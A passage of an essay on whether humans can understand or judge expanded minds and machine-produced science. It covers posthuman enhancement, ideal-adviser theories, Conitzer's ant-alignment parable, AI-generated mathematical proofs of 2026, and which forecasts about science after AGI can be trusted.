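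Bostrom answered the substance of Agar's case in a 2008 essay, before Agar's two books on the subject appeared. He grants that a change can be good in itself without being good for the person who undergoes it. If an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, turned into Joseph Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy composing. But becoming posthuman can preserve the person, and is most likely to do so if it adds abilities without removing old ones, happens gradually, and lets her choose each step freely. It also helps if she keeps her memories, many of her desires and her friends, and if the change makes sense as part of her life story.

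Bostrom also accepts that prior commitments can make the change bad for someone. If Mr Bloggs cares above all about respecting his wife's deepest wishes, and she can't bear the idea of his becoming posthuman, he may be better off as he is. But Bostrom thinks that most people's commitments would survive, and that an enhanced person could often keep them more reliably.

His strongest comparison is with growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as an infant and cares about different things, yet nobody thinks it was bad for her to grow up. He adds that if people normally went on to develop posthuman abilities, everyone would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a large change in values must be bad for the person. It is a weaker argument that the change would be good, because adults judge growing up by adult standards.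 Similarly, if people normally turned into vampires at forty, everyone over forty would presumably pity those who didn't, whether or not vampires had better lives.

Blackford is more sympathetic to radical enhancement than Agar, but he recommends reaching it by moderate steps. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student is aspiring, because she can watch doctors at work and see roughly what she will become. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure. Until some people have undergone radical enhancement, anyone who chooses it is on a risky adventure.

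Small steps would give the immunologist silver knowledge of each stage before she reached it, and a chance to stop. They wouldn't guarantee that her present self would approve of where she ended up. A man may move house every few years, each time to somewhere slightly larger and slightly further from his friends, and be pleased with every move. After the sixth, he lives four hours from everyone he knew, which he would have refused at the start. He may not mind by then, but Paul's two rows of numbers don't settle whether that makes it all right.

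### Asking someone who has tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has known both prefers. He thought such judges would rather be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagreed, it was because it knew only its own side of the question. By Mill's test, only the expanded self is qualified to compare life before and after the expansion, because it has known both.

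Bostrom uses the same reasoning about old age and disability. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a study in which researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. Of these, 40.8% would give up none, and another 27.8% at most one month in twelve. People answering on the patients' behalf expected them to give up much more. This is good evidence that people misjudge lives they haven't lived, and the present self is in that position when it judges expanded life.

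The insider can still be wrong. A pill whose only effect was to make people glad they took it would pass Mill's test, because everyone who had known life before and after the pill would prefer life after, even though it had improved nothing else. Your vampire friends would be just as enthusiastic if the bite worked like the pill as they would be if it had shown them something wonderful, so you couldn't tell from their enthusiasm which had happened. You would need to know why their preferences changed.

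Ideal-adviser theories try to ensure that the change happens for the right reasons. In the philosopher Peter Railton's influential 1986 version, what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she had all the relevant information, imagined it vividly and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, though not thirsty himself, would want the real Lonnie to have clear fluids, so those are what is good for him. Similarly, the immunologist's expanded self might have no use for sleep or company but could still see that her present self needs both.

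David Lewis's theory of value, which Bostrom borrows, bases value on what you would want to want after imagining it as fully as possible. If, as Paul argues, you can't imagine a vampire's life without being bitten, you can't meet Lewis's conditions for judging that life while you are still human. Bostrom also points out that even the best-placed people alive are not perfectly rational, informed or acquainted with what they are judging, so their approval doesn't prove that something is valuable. The same would be true of the immunologist after a thousandfold expansion, though she would be a much better adviser than anyone she knows now.

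In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed applying a similar idea to everyone at once, as the goal of a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In the simplest case, you choose box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense you want box B, and anyone can explain this to you in a sentence.

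Yudkowsky measured such cases by their distance from the present person. The diamond case is close. Other wishes are further off and would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. The most distant wishes would be incomprehensible to her. This gives the immunologist a partial test that doesn't depend on how pleased her expanded self is. If her expanded self gives up seeing patients because it has found a way to cure them all by post, it can explain that to her now and she will agree. If no explanation would persuade her, her expanded self might have understood something she can't, or it might have taken something like the pill, and she can't tell which.

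### An adviser with too many versions

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that ideal advisers may be impossible. To compare all the lives a person could lead, her adviser must know what each is like from the inside. One might be the life of an Amish woman who has no idea what the rest of society offers. An adviser who has already lived in New York can't know what that life is like, because she can't help comparing it with what she has seen. If she forgets each life before trying the next, she has nothing to compare at the end. Giving her all the memories back at once might not help, since nobody knows whether one mind could hold them together without changing what each was like.

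Sobel also pointed out that an adviser might conclude that the person she was advising would be better off dead. Some people think they would rather be dead than live with severe brain damage, and a being with enormously greater powers might feel the same about an ordinary human life. The advice would be sincere and well informed, but it is hard to believe that it would be right about the immunologist, who likes her life. Bostrom's patients suggest one reason it could be wrong. People who imagine losing their abilities tend to judge the resulting life too harshly, and an expanded self could make the same mistake about ordinary human life that the able-bodied make about paraplegia.

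Connie Rosati raised the further problem in 1995 that how a fact strikes someone depends on her temperament as well as her intelligence. A timid woman can read everything about mountaineering and still be unable to appreciate what climbers get out of it. To appreciate it fully, she would need some of a climber's boldness, and to appreciate every possible life, she would need many other people's traits too. Rosati argued that an adviser with all those traits would be so different from the timid woman that she might reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should count as hers.

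Sobel's first objection is less serious for the immunologist, because her adviser needs to compare only two lives and will really have lived both. Rosati's objection is more serious for her, because an expansion could give her new traits as well as new facts.

Even if every adviser were trustworthy, the immunologist would have to say which one she meant. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He had found this roughly the most plausible view available, but he worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive.

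Indeterminacy is a problem even when two advisers have learned the same things. Suppose one version of the immunologist spends ten years on the wards and then ten on pure mathematics, and another does the reverse. They finish with the same knowledge, but the first may have tired of the wards and fallen in love with mathematics, while the second may have found mathematics lonely and been glad to return to people. Both are fully informed versions of the same woman, and they disagree about what she should do with her life. This wouldn't matter much if different routes usually led to the same advice, but nobody has shown that they do.

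She could try to settle it by asking which route was best. If she judges by her present values, the adviser's authority comes partly from the person it was supposed to correct. If she judges by the adviser's values, she must already have picked the adviser, so the reasoning is circular. Carlsmith concludes that people can't go on forever trying to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often in the here and now. This seems right where the advisers disagree, but it gives her no reason to ignore them where they agree, such as when every informed version of Lonnie would tell him not to drink the milk.

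### The council on what ants would want

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer looks at the problem from the side of the less intelligent party, in this case people trying to direct a superintelligent AI. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes those humans' memoirs. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what people think is good for ants.

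In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside an ant colony, where killing it is most satisfying, and sometimes it eats a lot of ants before the humans reach it. This saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement works very well for them. The ants could not have foreseen it and would not understand it if somebody explained, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

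Conitzer tries several stricter arrangements. If the humans may study disease but can help the ants only by giving them information, they can't explain a fungus that is killing whole colonies. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can turn an infected ant away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal drug. In another version, nobody may alter ant hills, but everything else is allowed. The humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to keeping one planet safe for ants, and the ants never find out whether they would have liked to live anywhere else.

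The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has given up asking them and now relies on interpreting their behaviour. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. (At 99% of the speed of light, about seven years would pass at home for each year on board.)

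Conitzer isn't sure that the Council's question means anything, because ants that could understand spaceships would have to be very different from real ants. The Council might simply give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

Some of the Council's questions do seem to have answers. Ants defend their nests against anything that eats them, so an ant that learned what the farms were for, and changed in no other way, would have good reason to object to them. As with Lonnie and the milk, a new fact would show that a plan conflicts with an existing aim. But nothing ants do shows whether they would like to watch other colonies grow old. An ant would need something like curiosity to have an opinion about that, and the Council would have to decide how much to give it. That decision would determine whether the ant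 boarded the ship or stayed behind. Since real ants have no such curiosity, there seems to be no fact about which they would choose.

Unlike ants, people have plans, opinions about what sort of people they want to be, and a language for expressing both, so far more questions about what they would want should have answers. Some would still have no answer, like the one about the spaceship. If moral realism is true, a superior mind could look for the right answer instead of ours, but Conitzer notes that the right answer might be to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with lizards.

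He also lists ways in which the comparison could fail. Perhaps intelligence doesn't go much further than ours, and a superintelligent machine would understand every subject only about as well as a gifted person can understand a single subject after a lifetime's work. People could then follow its plans with effort and help. Conitzer doubts this, partly because physicists still have so little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. A machine might instead be far ahead in a few abilities, such as speed or engineering, or merely imitate people extremely well. Either kind could be dangerous without having concepts that people lack. A machine no cleverer than people could also be dangerous if it could build a cleverer one. Or a machine might surpass people at everything except knowing what it is like to be a person. Its makers would then have to find a way to explain this to it, which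 would be more manageable than the Council's task.

Conitzer deliberately sets aside the possibility that people might expand their own minds. If the immunologist did, she would be like an ant who had joined the Council. She would remember what she had wanted and could explain it to members who had never been ants, which would help a great deal with questions like the anteater farms. For the spaceship decision, the members would have to ask how her mind had been expanded, because if the process had made her more curious, she would probably vote to go.

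## Whether people can understand science done by machines

Suppose the immunologist expands her mind and then sends her old department a new drug for swollen joints, with a thousand pages on why it works. Her colleagues might do four things with it, and managing one doesn't guarantee the others.

People can check whether a drug calms the joints by giving it to half of a group of patients and a dummy pill to the rest. To use the drug, they need to know little more than the dose and the side effects. They can explain it if they can tell a student why it works. They understand it well enough to extend it if they can work out, without asking its discoverer, whether a similar drug might help people with psoriasis.

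The diabetes drug metformin shows that people can test and use a treatment without fully understanding it. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, yet nobody fully understands how it works, as the computational biologist Matthew Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem*. Doctors use it every day and can check that it lowers a patient's blood sugar. But anyone who wants to improve the drug has to work largely by trial and error where its effects remain unexplained.

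Extending a result is the hardest of the four to test. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, borrow the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists understand something if they can see roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation. A baker who knows why dough rises can tell without equations that a cold kitchen will slow it down. Krenn and Champion also imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists could check and use its predictions, but they would still want to know how it arrived at them.

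Mario Krenn had faced a small version of this problem in his own work. His programs design physics experiments that no human had found, and in 2017 one of them found a new way to entangle photons. People usually needed weeks to work out why such a design worked. His team then built a program called Theseus, which draws each design as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes whatever the design doesn't need. The physicists saw at once from one of these drawings why the solution worked, and they extended it to a more complicated kind of entanglement. The better notation made the machine's designs much easier to extend, which suggests that people may be able to understand a result even if they can't understand it in its first form.

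### After people stop leading

The late philosopher Paul Humphreys called today's arrangement, in which scientists hand parts of their work to computers, the hybrid scenario. *More-than-human science*, an essay by the philosopher Brandon Boesch, gives the example of the mathematician Katherine Johnson, who helped do the calculations for the first American space flights. By the time of the moon missions, less than a decade later, computers did most of this work, but people still decided where to send the rocket. In Humphreys's automated scenario, computers would also make those decisions and do the theorising, and science would no longer need people.

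According to Carter, Boesch argues that human curiosity can't be eliminated, so people would keep doing their own science alongside the machines. Chess offers some support, since people still play decades after computers began beating the best players. Carter writes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with chess programs. The comparison is less reassuring about funding, because a chess set costs very little, while a government seems unlikely to pay for a particle accelerator so that people can rediscover what a machine has already found.

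Carter is more worried about the machines' results. His "legibility problem" is the risk that people will be unable to follow scientific knowledge produced by AI, because it uses concepts that don't match theirs or because machines write it for other machines. Even if mechanistic interpretability showed everyone how a network works, its results could still be baffling. He fears that useful discoveries will be lost among more output than any institution can sort through, and he proposes new archives, along with systems built to explain findings rather than make them.

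He also writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", which his own example of metformin seems to contradict. Perhaps the best reading of this claim is that people need to understand only some things about a discovery. Doctors had to know how to make metformin, how much to give and to whom, but not everything it does in a cell. Carter replies that metformin had a long history of human work behind it, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that a drug discovered by a machine might have none. That would make people slower to trust the drug, but they could still test it in a clinical trial.

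The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described the automated scenario in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story that *Nature* published in 2000. In the story, "metahumans" are so far ahead that ordinary scientists no longer expect to make an original discovery. Some give up, while others spend their careers on a kind of hermeneutics, interpreting the metahumans' findings and taking their devices apart to see how they work. The narrator, writing as if for a scientific journal, consoles these scientists by pointing out that the people who invented the technology behind the metahumans were no smarter than they are.

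In Chiang's story, people struggle to understand the metahumans' science in large part because the metahumans take little trouble to explain it. But someone who is given a difficult proof by a machine can ask a machine to explain it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians faced a situation like the one in Chiang's story. The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

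On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) says Alpöge proved it with the assistance of Anthropic's model Claude, whereas *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) credits the model with producing the proof, so it isn't clear from these accounts how the two divided the thinking. A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said that they had confirmed the proof and had full confidence in it.

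Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Landymore, he first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was 60,000. He also guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Somebody reading the Lean code for ten hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would need about 13 years to finish.

Mathematicians can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by running its code, and they can use it straight away, because any theorem that assumed the hypothesis is now proved. Explaining the proof is harder. When Landymore's article appeared, people had had only the code to work from, and only for eight days, though the headline makes the difficulty sound like a limit of the human mind. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge to an audience that barely fitted in the lecture theatre,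 according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

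determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products to add up. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, although one would be useful. For example, if each row is a nurse, each column is a shift, and each entry is 1 if the nurse can work that shift and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to fill the rota.

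VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute, where "manageable" means no more than some fixed power of the table's size, such as n² or n⁵. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in the larger class VNP, and it is as hard as anything there, so the two classes differ exactly when the permanent has no such shortcut. Lance Fortnow, who writes a blog on the theory of computing with Bill Gasarch, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof sets a minimum number of steps that grows like

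2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

if one ignores a constant in the exponent and takes logarithms to base 2. On the right, the power of n keeps rising. It is 2 for a table with 256 rows and 3 for one with 134 million. It rises absurdly slowly, but it eventually passes any fixed power, which is all that the conjecture requires.

Anthropic credited its proof of VP ≠ VNP to a research version of Claude, which found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, adds that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. No mathematician had read the whole proof when it came out, so Lean checked it, as referees once would have. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, also with a formal version that a computer could check.

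Almost at once, people could say something about how these proofs worked. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that, from the little he understood so far, both seemed to begin with a difficult "compression" and end with diagonalization, which he called the oldest trick in the book. Cantor used diagonalization to prove his theorem about endless decimals. Given any list of them, he could build a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Fortnow gave a slightly fuller outline, in which Anthropic's proof uses a variant of one of Volker Strassen's tools to divide the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalization.

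Other experts can learn a proof's general method and where to look from an outline like this, but not enough to solve the next problem. The obvious next problem is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Fortnow thinks the new proof supplies no technique for it, because ordinary programs can do things that may be impossible with only additions and multiplications.

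### An algorithm that people simplified

Also on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast way to find a minimum spanning tree. Imagine a map of villages showing every road that could be built between them and what each would cost. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the villages. The new algorithm takes linear time, so doubling the size of the map roughly doubles the work, and it makes no random choices. Aaronson notes that earlier methods had come extremely close. One achieved linear time using random choices, and another exceeded linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it would stay below five for any map anyone could draw. Finding a linear-time method without random choices had been a major open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent roughly two years on it.

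The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra), with very little intellectual input from people. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Their simplification of the argument is rather strong evidence that they understood it, because they had to see which parts it could do without, whereas checking each line takes only patience. It also reverses how people usually imagine working with a computer, where a person has the idea and the machine tidies it up.

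### How quickly the explanations came

People had made more progress with some of that autumn's results, which had been out a little longer. In October OpenAI released an algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Suppose a host is choosing whom to invite from n people. Each friend she consults gives her three conditions, such as "Ann comes", "Bob stays away" or "Cara comes", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. There are 2ⁿ possible guest lists. The hypothesis was that every method of finding out whether some list satisfies all the friends takes time that grows exponentially, like 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly.

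People explained the result and began to extend it within days. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions of the proof, both of which gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument simpler. Bernardo Subercaseaux had meanwhile noticed a further consequence for a general type of computing machine.

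OpenAI's results of 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in estimating how many primes lie below a number to roughly a fixed power of that number. The power is less than one, but not necessarily the one half that the Riemann hypothesis implies. By 19 October number theorists had analyzed the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies only on hidden connections between existing concepts. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

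Proofs written by people can also take years to understand. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985, as a new graduate student, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he writes. He says he understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some other famous theorems, also by people.

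Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, calls what Fortnow's adviser wanted a "motivated explanation", one that answers the question "how would you think of that?" A proof usually begins with its definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces them in the middle, once the reader has seen the problem they solve. It may also begin with an idea that is slightly wrong. Carey's pupils got something like this when they met the puzzle about grains of rice before they could make sense of density. Sanderson makes videos about mathematics for the public, and he admits that a cynic could accuse him of promoting his own trade. He also concedes that no program will ever check explanations the way Lean checks proofs, because a computer can't simply mark them right or wrong. So although machines can find and check a proof in an afternoon, somebody still has to judge whether an explanation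 of it has worked.

### Whether solving was ever the point

On 11 September 2026, before any of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration. The version that Terence Tao (2026) posted, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

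A school can use exam marks to measure what its pupils have learned, because most of them can only get the marks by learning something. Once anyone can buy the answers, marks go up but no longer measure learning. Similarly, solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until they could teach them to students. The medallists fear that a flood of hurried solutions will damage that process. They write that without people willing to do the slow work, ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive".

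More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of it. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem and began by writing down the cubes, the differences between them, and then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He noticed that the rows always end in a constant. This didn't help him with Fermat, but he understood the subject better when he met it again at school. If a machine had given him the answer, he would have missed the afternoon he learned from. Gowers rejects the suggestion that understanding is the only proper goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems because it helps them do that. He sees nothing wrong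 with either temperament.

Proofs and Prompts published two more replies together in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has changed many times. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, took decades and runs to thousands of pages. No one mathematician can fully absorb it, but mathematicians build on it anyway. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding, but finds it odd to blame machines for being good at producing papers when universities have spent decades rewarding people for how many they publish.

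Nguyen is right that mathematicians have long used results they haven't fully understood, much as doctors use metformin. But somebody had understood each part of the classification, even if nobody had understood all of it. There may be parts of the 17 million lines of Lean that no person has understood. De Toffoli and Duede make this their main complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof in the traditional sense is something people can grasp and pass on, and that anyone can in principle check it without taking another person's word. They are right that the Lean code doesn't give people this. But "empty" seems too strong for a result that people can already use, and the complaint would no longer apply if somebody wrote a readable version.

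### Old parts in new arrangements

People had posed all these problems and understood them, but did not know the answers. It is harder to say whether the machines needed ideas that no person had conceived to reach those answers.

The quasi-Riemann proof apparently needed no new concepts. It is less clear whether the proof of VP ≠ VNP did. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports the view of Tom Gur at Cambridge that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Yet Fortnow and Aaronson recognised parts of it as familiar. Both descriptions could be accurate, as they were for the chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, which combined old elements in new ways. The "compression" step might contain a concept that deserves its own name, and if so, that concept was unconceived until November. The ideas behind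 the spanning-tree algorithm were at most unconceived, not beyond human understanding, because three people learned them. Nobody can yet classify the ideas in the Riemann proof.

People can also fail to anticipate what a machine will prove. In October OpenAI found a method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where the method taught in schools takes n³. For tables with a thousand rows, that would be under six million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors, which in practice are enormous. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he expected either a further improvement or a long silence, after which he would have begun to suspect that 2.25 was optimal. It had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it, but in November OpenAI proved a lower bound.

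Gasarch already had every concept he needed to ask the question, since proving that a task requires a certain number of steps is a standard aim in his field. He compares himself, with some reservations, to the people who for centuries felt sure that nobody could divide any given angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. They had no proof, and no concept of proving a construction impossible. Unlike them, Gasarch could have put his question into words at any time but didn't think of it. An outlook includes the questions a mind finds worth asking, so some of the difference between the immunologist and her expanded self may consist of questions she already has the concepts to ask but hasn't thought of. A short conversation would remove that part of the difference.

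### Why mathematics is the easy case

None of these results looks impossible for people to understand, but mathematics is the subject where an idea like that is least likely to turn up. A proof in Lean has to define every new concept using older ones, all the way back to a common library, so anyone can read the definition of any idea in the Riemann proof, however strange. At worst, readers could know every definition and still not follow why the proof works, like the child who knew all the rules of chess but could never follow why the player had resigned. As with the concepts inside a network, a serious sign of a limit would be an idea that machines used with ease and people still couldn't learn after years of trying. The Riemann proof has been out for two weeks, so it is too early to tell whether it contains such an idea.

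The results that people have explained were also the easiest to explain. Dunn and his colleagues explained the quasi-Riemann proof quickly, partly because it used techniques they had pioneered. The models had learned mathematics from human writing and were answering questions people had asked. A machine that chose its own problems and had spent years building on its own work might produce something much further from anyone's expertise.

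These systems are better than the best people at some kinds of problem, though in places perhaps not by much, and they are not a thousand times more intelligent than a mathematician. A schoolgirl can usually follow her teacher's solution to a problem she couldn't solve herself, which is a good reason to think that people can learn from minds slightly better than their own. But it is very weak evidence that she could follow the proof of Fermat's last theorem, and even weaker evidence that she could follow a mind as far beyond Andrew Wiles, who proved it, as he is beyond her.

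The immunologist's colleagues would also be worse off than the mathematicians because they have no equivalent of Lean. A trial of her drug could take years, and it would show whether their patients' joints improved but not whether the thousand pages were right.

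## Which forecasts about science after AGI can be trusted

A drug trial that follows patients for two years will take at least two years, however intelligent the drug's inventor is. This forecast is fairly safe because it assumes nothing about how superior minds see the world. A forecast that biologists in 2060 will no longer speak of an immune system is a guess about their outlook, and nobody has good grounds for it now.

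Most forecasts like these are about the years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work people can. They differ in how much they assume about what a superior mind will think and want.

| Kind of forecast | Example | What it assumes about the future outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on any mind | Nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine | Nothing, if present theory is right |
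| Feasible engineering | A probe could reach another galaxy | Nothing about "could", a lot about "will" |
| Pace | Ten years will bring a century of progress | That today's measures of progress still make sense |
| Answers to present questions | Doctors will know what starts arthritis | That the question survives |
| New concepts | A particular idea will replace the immune system | The content of the outlook itself |
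| Choice of questions | Most biologists will study ageing | What future scientists will care about |

Many forecasts combine several kinds of prediction. "AI will cure cancer within ten years" is partly about what is possible and partly about pace, and it also assumes that scientists will still treat cancer as one problem and want to solve it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part separately.

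### Limits on any mind

The firmest forecasts come from physics. The star nearest to the sun is 4.2 light years away, so a radio signal takes nearly eight and a half years to get there and back, whoever sends it. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, the physicist Damon Binder uses the second law of thermodynamics to calculate the minimum energy needed to make various materials. Making aluminium from ore takes at least about 29 megajoules per kilogram, enough to run a two-kilowatt kettle for four hours. The best smelters already use no more than about twice the minimum, so a superior mind could at most roughly halve their energy use.

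A limit can also be closer than it looks. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy assumed that the world's energy use would grow by 2.3% a year from 12 terawatts, or tenfold every century. The sunlight reaching the earth supplies almost 9,000 times as much energy as people then used, but at that growth rate demand would exceed it in under 400 years, and would exceed the sun's entire output in about 1,350.

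The time experiments take is a softer limit. Researchers who want to know whether a drug protects joints for ten years have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that predicts the result, such as a substance in the blood. A superior mind might discover such a sign in old hospital records. It would still need evidence that the sign is reliable for a new type of drug, and some of that evidence could take years to collect.

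Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues for a limit on prediction itself. Imagine a row of black and white cells, and a rule that produces the next row from it. If the rule is to swap every colour, anyone can describe the row after a million steps at once, because an even number of swaps changes nothing. Now take a rule that Wolfram calls rule 30. Write black as 1 and white as 0, and look at the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rows are

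1

111

11001

1101111

110010001

Further down, much of the pattern looks random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out how it ends without doing about as much work as the process itself. He thinks everything in nature is a computation. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than those of what it predicts. If he is right, even a superior mind would often have to go through all the steps, so no AI could ever "solve science" completely.

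The principle is a broad, unproven conjecture about nature. Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar system and found that it predicted the simple parts well and the complicated parts only roughly. That network had about 800,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by today's standards, so its failures are weak evidence about what a superior mind could predict.

Even if Wolfram is right, his limit rules out less than it seems to. He accepts that every irreducible process has "pockets of reducibility", aspects that can be predicted with much less work. Nobody can say where each molecule of air in a bicycle tyre will be in an hour, but the cyclist only needs to know the pressure. A protein's atoms go through an enormous number of steps as it folds, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures without simulating those steps.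 So although a forecaster can say that no mind will predict everything in detail, she can't safely name a particular thing that no mind will predict.

Any stated limit may also rest on a theory that scientists will replace. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. The most powerful energy source he knew of was the sun's own shrinkage under gravity. Dividing the energy this could have released by the rate at which the sun gives off energy gives roughly

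3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules / 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts = 10¹⁵ seconds

or about 30 million years. The sun is in fact about 4.6 billion years old, because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had conceived of. Kelvin did allow for sources of energy that were still unknown. His mistake was in the list of sources, and the conservation of energy came through unharmed. So a limit that follows from a general law deserves much more trust than one that somebody reached by adding up all the methods known today.

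### What known physics allows

Exploratory engineering is the attempt to work out which machines known physics allows and which of those people could plausibly build one day. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used it in *Eternity in six hours* to ask whether people could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to automate any task and copy anything nature does, including reproduction and thought.

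The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the electricity to dig up the planet and turn half of it into mirrors and collectors that orbit the sun, which supply electricity for more digging. If each batch of material takes five years to process and put in place, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four.

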